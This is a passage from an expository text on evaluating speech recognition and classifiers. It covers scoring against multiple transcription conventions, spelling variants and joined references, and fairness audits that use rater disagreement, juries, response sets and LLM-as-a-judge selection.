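Choi and colleagues propose two ways to report several scores. A WER-Set lists the WER under each convention, and a WER-Range gives only the lowest and the highest. For version 2 of Rev's system in verbatim mode, these are:

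WER-Set = { 9.81% (verbatim), 10.46% (legal), 17.38% (clean) }

WER-Range = [9.81%, 17.38%]

The range does not show which convention produced each end. Version 2 in non-verbatim mode has a range of 9.04% to 16.18%. Both ends are lower than in verbatim mode, so a buyer who saw only the ranges would choose non-verbatim mode for any purpose. But a therapist who needs verbatim transcripts would get a WER of 16.18% instead of 9.81%. The WER-Set prevents this mistake and takes no more work to produce.

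A narrow range can also be misleading, because a system can be consistently inaccurate. CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range in the study, 4.45 points, but its WER was at least 26.20% under every convention. A system that output nothing would have a range of zero, because its WER would always be 100%.

A fairness audit needs a separate set of scores for each group, because the choice of convention can affect one group's scores far more than another's. With the verbatim mode of version 2, the range was nearly three times as wide for speakers with non-fluent aphasia as for control speakers. Separate scores also let the auditor calculate the gap under each convention, as described earlier.

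Choi and colleagues reject averaging the scores, although it would be simpler, for three reasons. Weighting every convention equally is a value judgement. An average also hides how much the scores vary. And it is again a single number, which readers may take for the system's true accuracy. Rev's figures support the second objection. The averages for the two modes of version 2 are 12.6% and 12.2%, which makes the choice between them look unimportant.

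An average could still help a company that must use one output for several purposes, if the company knows how often each purpose occurs and weights the scores accordingly. Without those frequencies, the result depends on which conventions happen to be on the list. For instance, adding a second style of clean transcript would pull every average towards the clean score.

### Crediting the best match

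Scoring against several references comes from machine translation, where most sentences have more than one good translation. BLEU, a score from 2002, compares a machine's output with one or more professional translations and gives credit for wording that appears in any of them. Its designers modelled it on the word error rate used in speech recognition, but speech researchers were slower to use several references.

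*Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules* (Ali, Magdy and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to dialectal Arabic, which has no standard spelling. Five people transcribed each segment of speech. In a companion paper, Ali, Magdy and Renals count a recognized word as correct if any of the five spelled it the same way.

This rule can change the score considerably. In *WERd* (2017), a system had a WER of roughly 40% to 50% against each of five transcripts, but only 25.3% when its output could match any of them. One reason was that some transcribers wrote foreign words such as "BBC" in Arabic letters and others in Latin ones. *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017) reports a smaller effect in a contest whose four transcribers disagreed with each other about 13% of the time. Accepting any of their versions lowered the baseline system's WER from an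 average of 63.2% to 58.0%.

Some tests still accept only one spelling of each word. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports word error rates between 48.8% and 61.8% for eleven dictation systems on Emirati Arabic, and notes that some of these errors may be correct words spelled differently.

For English, McNamara and colleagues combined a verbatim and a clean transcript into one branching reference. Their software aligns the two transcripts and builds a single path wherever they agree, which splits into two branches, one for each transcript, wherever they differ. It then finds the path that best fits a system's output and counts the errors along it.

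The team tested this on the 16 hours of podcasts described earlier and on 10 hours of earnings calls with speakers from many countries. The table shows the WER for three of the configurations. The last column counts errors only in passages where both transcripts agree.

| Recordings | System | Verbatim | Clean | Joined | Agreed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |
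| Podcasts | Rev, verbatim mode | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Podcasts | Rev, non-verbatim mode | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |
| Earnings calls | OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Earnings calls | Rev, verbatim mode | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
| Earnings calls | Rev, non-verbatim mode | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |

On the podcasts, scoring against the joined reference lowered the OpenAI system's WER well below the 9.23% reached with the cleaning rules discussed earlier. It also reduced the difference between Rev's two modes to 0.19 points, so most of their apparent difference came from style.

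On the earnings calls, one of Rev's modes had the lowest WER on each single reference, but OpenAI's system did best on the joined reference and on the agreed passages. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's systems were better at reproducing the style of the transcripts and OpenAI's at capturing the content. The result for OpenAI is more convincing because Rev's own transcribers wrote both references.

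### What a joined reference can hide

A joined reference accepts combinations that no transcriber wrote. The verbatim and clean transcripts of Speaker A's sentence from the earlier example, "I um I want the the blue cup", differ in two places: the "I um" at the start and the repeated "the". With two branches at each place, the joined reference has four paths, but transcribers wrote only two of them. With k such places there are 2^k paths, so a recording with 20 of them has more than a million.

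Suppose a system outputs "I um I want the blue cup", which keeps the first disfluency and drops the second. Its WER is 12.5% (1/8) on the verbatim transcript and 40% (2/5) on the clean one. On the joined reference it is zero, even though a therapist counting disfluencies would find only one of the two and someone who wanted clean text would have to edit the sentence.

McNamara and colleagues limited this problem by keeping each stretch of disagreement whole. Letting the path split at every word would have lowered the error rates further, but the reference would also have accepted "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". Their method prevents a switch of style within a stretch, but not between stretches.

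An auditor can look for this inconsistency by comparing the joined score with the best single score. On the earnings calls, Rev's non-verbatim mode improved only from 5.37% to 5.29%, which suggests that it followed the clean style closely. OpenAI's system improved from 6.41% to 4.50%, so it probably mixed styles more. The comparison is only a rough guide because an output that repeats one transcriber's slip also counts as correct against a joined reference.

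The number of reference words also depends on the path, and the same mistake raises the WER more on a shorter path. On the podcasts, the output of Parakeet-CTC, an openly available model, matched a path of 184,918 words, compared with 182,711 for OpenAI's output. This 1.2% difference hardly matters, but it could be much larger for speakers who often repeat themselves.

The main limitation of best-match scoring for a fairness audit is that it tends to lower everyone's error rate and does not by itself show which groups benefited most. McNamara and colleagues report results for whole sets of recordings, not for groups of speakers. To find out whether the gap between groups has changed, an auditor needs each group's error rate before and after accepting the alternatives.

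Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, made lists of acceptable spellings for a benchmark in 22 Indian languages. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed the variants, and 61 native-speaking transcribers corrected them. Accepting the variants lowered the average error rate by about 14 points for Malayalam and Tamil but only about 5 for Gujarati and Marathi, whose spelling is more standardized.

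Scored against a single spelling, their version of the Canary model had a WER of 30.1% for Malayalam and 14.6% for Gujarati, a gap of 15.5 points. When spelling variants were also accepted, the WERs were 16.0% and 9.7%, a gap of 6.3 points. More than half of the original gap therefore came from accepting only one spelling. The rest could come from the system, the recordings or ambiguities that the variant lists did not cover.

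The variants also narrowed the gap between systems. Gemini's error rate was on average 18.1 points higher than Canary's with single spellings and 11.5 points higher with the variants. Gemini had proposed the variants, so the lists might favour its spellings. But on Tamil, where its error rate fell by 23 points, the error rates of two commercial systems also fell, by about 18 and 21 points, so any such bias probably explains little of the change.

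*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark that combines spelling variants with information about the speakers. It covers 100 hours of speech in the same 22 languages and takes its candidate spellings from the outputs of several speech recognition systems. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was at least 5 points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates, while the other systems showed little difference. Because the benchmark accepts spelling variants, they cannot easily explain this gap. However, the paper does not report the gap when scoring against a single spelling, so these results do not show how much accepting variants changed it.

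Best-match scoring can reward errors in the references it accepts. If one transcriber changes "she be working" to "she's working", a system that makes the same change will get full credit even though it loses the speaker's meaning. McNamara and colleagues recognize that extra references can mask human mistakes, and suggest that a vote among three or more transcripts could correct them. But a vote could make this example worse, because two transcribers who standardize the grammar would outvote one who knows the dialect.

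Despite these problems, a single reference can be more misleading than several, especially when developers train on data from the same source. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, trained Whisper further on a collection of Russian voice messages and tested it on 500 clips from that collection. The WER of one version fell by about 3 points when scored against the original transcripts, but did not improve when scored against new transcripts that listed every acceptable alternative. The model had learned the collection's way of writing, including its spelling of a common swear word, without getting better at recognizing speech. A developer who claimed to have narrowed a fairness gap by training on one group's recordings could make the same mistake.

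### Scoring only where the transcripts agree

McNamara and colleagues' other method avoids the choice between branches by counting errors only in passages where the verbatim and clean transcripts are identical. It still aligns each output with the joined reference. Every system then has nearly the same words to recognize. On the podcasts, the difference in word count between Parakeet-CTC and OpenAI fell from 1.2% to 0.3%.

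The score is useful for comparing how well systems recognize words that everybody would write down. On the podcasts, it covers about 93% of the words on the path that OpenAI's output followed. It would cover less of more disfluent speech. The two transcripts of Speaker A's sentence agree on five of the eight words in the verbatim version, and those of Speaker B's agree on five of six, so an auditor who used only the passages where the transcripts agree would ignore three of Speaker A's words and one of Speaker B's.

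Systems may also make the most errors in the ignored passages. Markl and Lai (2021), in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, tested Google's speech recognition on 13 audio diaries that residents of Edinburgh and the surrounding area recorded about the COVID-19 pandemic. Errors seemed to be more common near hesitations and repetitions. Some of these errors would fall on agreed words and still count, but a garbled false start would be ignored.

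Dialect causes a similar problem. If one reference transcript has "she be working" and another has "she's working", the score doesn't measure the grammatical difference between them. A system could then change every such phrase to standard English and still appear to treat speakers of African American English as well as anyone else.

Sedukhin and Kostin let annotators exclude speech in another way, by marking unclear passages with a symbol that matches any words. This is sensible when nobody can tell what the speaker said. But annotators unfamiliar with an accent may mark more of its speakers' words as unclear, and the group's measured error would then fall because the annotators had trouble understanding the accent. Auditors should therefore report the share of each group's words that the score leaves out.

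### Choosing the reference by purpose

An auditor who knows what a transcript is for can avoid many of these compromises by choosing the convention that purpose requires, telling the system to follow it, and scoring the output against a reference written the same way. If the system then leaves in an "um" that the instructions exclude, the user can reasonably call it an error.

This requires a system that can follow such instructions. Wagner and colleagues trained a version of Whisper with special markers that request either verbatim or clean text. They tested it on English recordings with planned disfluencies:

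| Instruction | WER of verbatim output on verbatim references | WER of clean output on clean references |
|---|---|---|
| With markers | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| Without markers | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Without the markers, the model produced the same kind of output for both tests, and leaving in many disfluencies hurt its score on the clean references. The instruction halved the error on clean references without a new recognition model. Extra words still accounted for 4.2 of the remaining 9.4 points, so the system did not follow the instruction perfectly.

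In Choi and colleagues' results for Rev, when each of the five configurations is scored on the convention it is supposed to follow, the fairness gap between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and control speakers ranges from 10.72 to 16.75 points. Scoring against the wrong kind of reference cannot explain these gaps, although they may partly reflect failures to follow the intended convention.

A purpose-specific reference can also reveal correction work that best-match scoring would miss. The social scientists who collected the Edinburgh diaries wanted hesitations and false starts in the transcripts, because these carry information about how people talk. Google's system left out fillers and broken-off words, so researchers had to restore them by hand. Markl and Lai warn that for less fluent speakers this extra work could cancel out the benefit of using the software. A joined reference would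 count many of the omissions as correct and so overstate the system's usefulness for these speakers.

Some newer benchmarks have a stated purpose. *AgenticASR* (2026) introduces one for software that turns speech into a clean written version of the speaker's final message. It has 917 utterances from ten settings, such as meetings, navigation and customer service, and 6,637 scoring questions, about seven per utterance. The sentences came from written online media, and the benchmark added spoken counterparts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the software would work for people whose speech is disfluent because of aphasia or a stutter.

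Fixing the convention can still leave more than one correct transcript. In an example from Toyin and colleagues, Whisper wrote "20 percent environmental" where the intended reference had "twenty percent environmental", and got a WER of 33%. They recommend reporting a measure of similarity in meaning alongside WER when the purpose is to capture the intended message. But these measures have weaknesses too. BERTScore, for example, gave "your your your bullet" a score of 0.84 out of 1 as a version of "you're a bully".

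Combining two of the designs works better in such cases. An auditor can first choose between verbatim and clean transcripts, then accept several spellings or number formats within that style. The system gets credit for harmless variation, but not for switching between styles.

This approach is less suitable for a general leaderboard, whose readers have different purposes. It also cannot settle a disagreement about the purpose. If people who stutter want clean text and their therapists want verbatim text, the auditor needs to run two tests and keep the results separate.

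### Costs and a plan for adopting several references

Almost all of the extra cost is for human work. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor runs each system only once per recording, however many references there are, and that comparing the output with another transcript takes very little computing. But people must transcribe all the audio again for each convention, so three transcripts of their nine hours of recordings require 27 hours of audio to be transcribed. McNamara and colleagues estimate that two references cost about twice as much as one, and expect this to discourage adoption.

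Auditors can spread the cost of transcription by reusing a benchmark's transcripts for every system later tested on it. Choi and colleagues also suggest using simple rules to turn a careful verbatim transcript into the other versions. This works best when the transcriber has marked the disfluencies, as in the notation for stuttered speech described earlier. Without such marks, rules can miss longer repetitions, as they did on the podcasts.

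Software can help with the rest. In the study of 22 Indian languages, checking a list of suggested spellings took 1.2 minutes per utterance, compared with 2.4 minutes for writing a new transcript. For the benchmark's 40,300 utterances, that is about 800 hours instead of 1,600. Wagner and colleagues' system can also use the recording to add disfluencies to a clean transcript. On a test set of meetings, its transcripts had a WER of 4.4% against human verbatim transcripts. A person should still check such a transcript before it becomes a reference, because its errors may resemble those of the systems under test.

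Choi and colleagues argue that companies that market speech technology as suitable for everyone have an obligation to test it against the conventions of the communities they claim to serve. For organizations with limited budgets, they propose four stages:

1. Name the convention next to every WER.
2. Produce several transcripts for a representative 10% to 20% of the recordings. If the WER-Range is narrow, one reference is enough for the rest.
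3. If the range is wide, produce several references for the groups most likely to be affected, such as people with speech disorders, children, and speakers of nonstandard dialects or a second language.
4. Contribute the transcripts to public datasets and persuade funders to pay for more of them.

The second stage needs more detail before an auditor can rely on it, because Choi and colleagues do not say how narrow a range has to be. A reasonable limit depends on whether another convention could change the buyer's decision.

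A representative sample can also miss the people the plan is supposed to protect. Suppose 95% of a test's recordings come from speakers like the control group and 5% from speakers like those with non-fluent aphasia. With Rev's version 2 in verbatim mode, the WER-Range would be 5.1 points wide overall but 12.9 points wide for the smaller group. An auditor looking only at the overall range might stop too early.

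The subsample should therefore include enough speakers from each group, even if that makes it less representative of the whole. In Choi and colleagues' data, a fifth of the 12 speakers with non-fluent aphasia would be only two or three people. For a group that small, transcribing every recording under each convention would be safer than sampling and would add little to the total cost.

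## Scoring against many raters' judgements

When the task is to judge whether a post is offensive or an answer is helpful, an auditor usually has several people's judgements rather than written references. The common practice is to keep the majority judgement and discard the rest. Other designs keep every judgement and differ mainly in how much a minority view affects the score.

Suppose ten people rate the same post. Four belong to the author's community and six are outsiders. All six outsiders and one community member call the post offensive, while the other three members say it is not. A filter that labels the post "offensive" would get these results:

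| Design | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Offensive" | Correct |
| Distribution of labels | 70% "offensive", 30% "not offensive" | Distance of 0.6, where 0 is a perfect match |
| Separate scores | Each rater's own answer | Right for 6 of 6 outsiders and 1 of 4 members |
| Jury with seven of ten seats for members | Majority of the predicted votes | Wrong |

### Comparing distributions of labels

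An auditor can record the share of raters who chose each answer and compare these shares with the probabilities that the system gives. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a research competition on learning from disagreement, uses the Manhattan distance for some of its datasets. To calculate it, you take the difference between the two figures for each answer and add up the differences. A filter that is certain the post is offensive gives 100% and 0%, so its distance from the raters is

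|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3| = 0.6

A filter that gives 80% and 20% has a distance of 0.2. Ignoring three dissenters out of ten gives a distance of 0.6 and ignoring one gives 0.2, so a minority view counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Scoring against the majority label would penalize neither omission.

For ratings on a scale, the competition uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. Suppose seven people rate a post 4 out of 5 for offensiveness and three rate it 1. One system predicts seven ratings of 4 and three of 2, and another predicts ten ratings of 4. The Manhattan distance is 0.6 for both. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 for the first system, because three-tenths of its predicted ratings are one step too high, and 0.9 for the second, because three-tenths are three steps too high.

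Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, which can mislead a fairness audit. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores 0 when the raters are unanimous but 0.61 when they split seven to three. A flawless system would therefore appear to do worse on posts by a group whose language raters often disagree about. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, also warns that cross-entropy can penalize systems unfairly.

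A distribution for the whole panel does not show who disagreed. A filter that gives 70% to "offensive" and 30% to the other label exactly matches the combined distribution of the ten raters. But if the auditor separates the raters, the filter's distance is 0.6 from the outsiders, who all said "offensive", and 0.9 from the community members, only a quarter of whom said so. This is a gap between groups of raters. An auditor who also wants to measure the gap between groups of authors would need to compare the average distance for posts by each group.

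### Separate scores for each rater or group

The same competition also tested whether systems could predict each rater's answers. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with language models whose prompts included example ratings. Combining the predicted answers also produced competitive estimates of the overall distribution, so a system built to predict individual raters can be useful for both kinds of scoring.

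If a system gives the same answer for everyone, the auditor can still check whose judgements that answer matches. In the example, "offensive" agrees with seven of the ten raters, or 70%. This figure weights each rater equally, so the six outsiders influence it more than the four members do. Averaging the outsiders' rate (100%) and the members' rate (25%) gives 62.5% and weights the two groups equally, whatever their size. Reporting the two groups' rates separately avoids having to choose weights.

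A content filter has to make one decision about each post, so it cannot agree with every rater when raters disagree. If it labeled the post "not offensive", it would agree with three of the four members and none of the outsiders. The gap would again be 75 points, but in the members' favor. A low score for one group of raters may therefore result from choosing between conflicting views rather than from misinterpreting the post.

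### Juries with a stated composition

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to make that choice explicit. The developer starts with a dataset labeled by people from different groups and decides how many jury seats each group gets. A model learns to predict how each labeler would vote. For a new post, the software draws labelers at random to fill the seats, predicts their votes and averages them. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages, so the result does not depend on one unusual draw.

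Suppose that labelers in a larger dataset would vote as the ten raters did, with all the outsiders and a quarter of the members calling the post offensive. If members have a share m of the seats, the expected share of "offensive" votes is

(1 − m) + 0.25 × m = 1 − 0.75m

If members hold four of the ten seats, as in the original panel, 70% of the jury votes "offensive". If they hold seven, the share falls to 47.5% and the verdict changes to "not offensive". The developer therefore decides how much the members' view counts by choosing how many seats they get. An auditor who uses such a jury as a reference should publish its composition next to the score because the score depends on it, just as a word error rate depends on the transcription convention and should be reported with it.

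### When a rater finds both answers reasonable

These designs all assume that each rater has one answer, but a rater might find a post offensive on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. They call the marked answers a response set, and contrast it with a forced choice, in which the rater must select only one.

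The same forced-choice result can come from panels with very different opinions:

| | Accept only "offensive" | Accept only "not offensive" | Accept both | Forced-choice vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 to 3 |
| Second panel | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 to 3 |

In the first panel, three of the five people who accept both answers happened to choose "offensive". Suppose a platform leaves a post up if at least half of raters consider "not offensive" a reasonable answer. Six people in the first panel do, so the post stays up, but only three in the second do, so it comes down. An auditor who had only the forced choices could not tell which decision the rule required.

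An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how opinions become forced choices:

O = F × E × θ

Here O is the share of raters who choose each answer, and it depends on three things:

- θ is the share of raters who would accept each response set if they considered the item carefully. It represents real differences of interpretation.
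- E gives the probability that a slip changes one response set into another, for example because a rater overlooks a reading.
- F gives the probability that a rater with a particular response set chooses each answer when forced to pick one.

In the first panel, θ is 40% for only "offensive", 10% for only "not offensive" and 50% for both. If people who accept both choose "offensive" 60% of the time and nobody makes a slip, the expected share of "offensive" answers is 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. If one in five of the people who would accept both overlooks the harmless reading, the share who accept only "offensive" rises to 50% and the share who accept both falls to 40%. The expected share of "offensive" answers is then 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 74%, even though nobody's considered opinion has changed.

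Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no slips, an auditor cannot work out θ from forced choices unless the task has a separate option for every response set. A yes/no task has three possible sets, so adding a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable solves the problem. This is harder to do for a five-point scale, which has 31 possible sets.

### How forced choices affect the selection of a judge model

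Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem in "LLM-as-a-judge" evaluation, where a large language model replaces the people who rate another AI system's outputs. Developers usually decide whether to trust such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human ratings. Auditors who use a judge model's ratings as reference labels rely on the same check.

The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, and nine commercial language models. Each model rated the items by forced choice and by response set. The team then selected the best judge using various measures of agreement with human raters, and tested how well it filtered items and estimated how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic. Filtering requires making the same decisions about individual items as human raters would.

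Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected by the usual method, which relies on forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

A person and a model may both rate "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable answers but differ in which one they usually choose when allowed only one. If the person usually chooses "toxic" and the model usually chooses "not toxic", a forced-choice comparison counts this as disagreement. It can also count a match when they choose the same answer but differ on whether the other one is reasonable.

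Response sets allow a more direct comparison. For each answer, the auditor calculates the share of people who accept it and the share of the model's repeated responses that include it, then squares the difference. In the first panel, 90% accept "offensive" and 60% accept "not offensive". A judge model that never accepts both, and answers "offensive" 70% of the time, matches the forced-choice vote exactly. Its error on response sets is nevertheless

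(0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.13

In a version of the experiments with eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure for judging whether summaries were fluent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same model came first on both a standard agreement measure and the practical test.

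The main weakness of this evidence is that the human response sets were reconstructed. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the team had to assume what share of people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tested a range of shares based on the models' behavior. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until this share reached about 20% to 30%. How serious the problem is in practice therefore depends on how often people accept more than one answer, which the experiments did not measure.

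The method is also limited for fairness audits because Guerdan and colleagues assume that everyone with the same response set is equally likely to choose each answer, and groups may differ in this respect. Suppose the first panel consists of the ten raters from the original example, and two outsiders and three community members accept both answers. Both outsiders chose "offensive", but two of the three members chose "not offensive". In the forced choices, the groups then differ by 75 points in how often they call the post offensive. In the response sets, all six outsiders and three of the four members consider "offensive" reasonable, a gap of only 25 points.

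An auditor who already has a forced-choice dataset does not have to start again. In the experiments, 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set for the same item, were enough to correct most of the distortion. For a fairness audit, the pairs should come from every group so that the auditor can check whether the groups resolve doubts differently. Response sets may take raters more effort and therefore cost more, especially when there are many options.

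### Raters whom models predict poorly

Predicting individual answers helps a minority only if the predictions are accurate for that minority. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Each algorithm learned from most of the ratings in a dataset and predicted some that the team had held back.

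For each rater, the team calculated the average share of other raters who gave a different answer to the same text. In the example, a rater who says "not offensive" disagrees with seven of the nine other raters, or 78%, and a rater who says "offensive" disagrees with three, or 33%.

The algorithms predicted a person's ratings less accurately the more that person disagreed with other raters. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in squared error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), where 1 is the square of the full rating range. On a 100-point rating scale, that would raise a typical error of 30 points to about 34. The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one of the six families of algorithms.

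The researchers also expected worse predictions for people who supplied fewer ratings, but found no significant effect. This suggests that collecting more ratings from dissenters might not be enough to make predictions as good for them as for other raters. However, the study compared existing raters and did not test what happens when the same person supplies more ratings.

Some of these hard-to-predict raters may be careless. A person who clicks at random disagrees with others and is difficult to predict, just like a person with a consistent but unpopular view. According to research that Xu and Jurgens cite, raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. An auditor can ask people to rate some items twice to help tell these two kinds of rater apart.

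Poor predictions of raters' judgements could defeat the purpose of a jury. The example jury, with seven seats for community members, returned "not offensive" because only a quarter of members would call the post offensive. If the model wrongly predicted 40%, the expected share of "offensive" votes would be 58%, and the verdict would match the outsiders' view despite the community's extra seats.

### Describing disagreement and deciding what is fair

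Xu and Jurgens conclude that most fairness evaluations in this field are "descriptive rather than normative". Researchers report that a model fits some groups better than others but do not say what difference would be acceptable, or why.

Knowing whether a filter agrees equally with each group is not enough to decide whether it is fair. If raters split on many posts as they do in the example, a filter that tossed a coin for each post would agree with each group half the time on average. The gap would be zero, but the filter would treat similar posts differently for no reason. A filter that always followed the members' majority would have a gap of 75 points, but a platform might defend it on the grounds that members understand the language better.

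The survey recommends adapting established criteria, such as statistical parity and equal opportunity, and drawing on epistemic justice. Equal opportunity requires someone to decide which posts really are offensive, so it brings back the disagreement these designs try to preserve. Xu and Jurgens also suggest checking whether a model preserves the pattern of which raters agree with each other. This check would show whether the model represents the disagreement accurately. But an accurate model would represent prejudiced raters too, so a platform still has to decide whose judgement should matter for a given decision.

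### How well a person's group predicts their answer

Juries and group scores rely on categories such as race or gender, which often predict individual judgements poorly. Xu and Jurgens review studies in which demographics did not consistently explain answers on less socially sensitive tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. Adding demographics to models sometimes brought little improvement, and one study suggests that such models mainly learn to recognize individual raters. Another study found that people's moral values mattered more than their geographic or cultural background when they judged offensiveness.

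The ten raters in the example therefore divide much more neatly than real groups usually do. Reserving a seat for a community member does not guarantee that the juror will hold the view the developer expected. A developer who wants to represent a particular attitude or experience will probably do better by asking raters about it directly than by inferring it from their demographics.

A weak predictor of individual answers can still matter for an audit. Suppose 40% of a community's members and 50% of outsiders call a certain kind of post offensive. If the groups are the same size, group membership would explain only 1% of the variation in answers. But if each group gave 1,000 ratings of such posts, outsiders would give about 100 more "offensive" labels than members. An auditor can measure this average difference without claiming to know what any one person thinks.

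### Small groups of raters

Estimates for small groups are also very uncertain. Three of the four community members in the example said "not offensive". If the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all members who would say the same would be about 19% to 99%. We would learn more about those four people by having them rate hundreds of posts, but little about the rest of the community.

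Small panels can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose 70% of people in each of two groups find a certain kind of post offensive, and a system predicts exactly 70%. With ten raters per post, the average Manhattan distance would still be 0.22, because a random panel usually does not split exactly seven to three. With three raters, it would be 0.41. If an auditor had ten raters from one group and three from the other, the system would wrongly appear to fit the second group worse. Adding more posts would not remove this difference, because the expected distance is too high for every post. Using the same number of raters from each group would remove it in this case.

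Some models deal with sparse data by assuming that raters resemble others in their group or in the whole population. Xu and Jurgens find that this approach is among the most successful for prediction, but it can hide differences within a group. When a group has few raters, the predictions may also reflect stereotypes about it.

### Which rule each rater followed

A split vote does not show why raters disagreed. Suppose seven of ten raters label a post offensive and three do not. The seven might have asked whether the post could offend anyone, while the other three asked whether it offended them. In that case, they used different labeling conventions and might have agreed completely if they had answered the same question. Alternatively, all ten might have applied the same rule but interpreted the post differently, which would produce the same 70% to 30% split.

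Chew and colleagues needed more than labels to distinguish the causes of disagreement. They used a dataset of 500 items in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and wrote an explanation for each answer. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. Yet the odds that people rejected their own earlier answers were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Many of the labels that differed from the consensus therefore seem to have been deliberate judgements rather than mistakes. The first comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of the labels to identify ambiguous items. Neither comparison shows that people followed different conventions,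 since two people can stand by different answers without having followed different rules.

Response sets also don't show why a rater marked more than one answer. Someone who marks both might know of two moderation policies or might be unsure what the author meant.

An auditor can find out how much of a disagreement comes from the rule raters apply by assigning the rule instead of inferring it afterwards. Half of the raters in each group, chosen at random, could answer "Could this offend anyone?" and the other half "Does this offend you?" The difference between the halves would show the effect of the question, and the disagreement within each half would show how much people differ when they answer the same question. The auditor could then score the system separately against each half's distribution of answers, though keeping the same number of raters for each question would require twice as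 many people.
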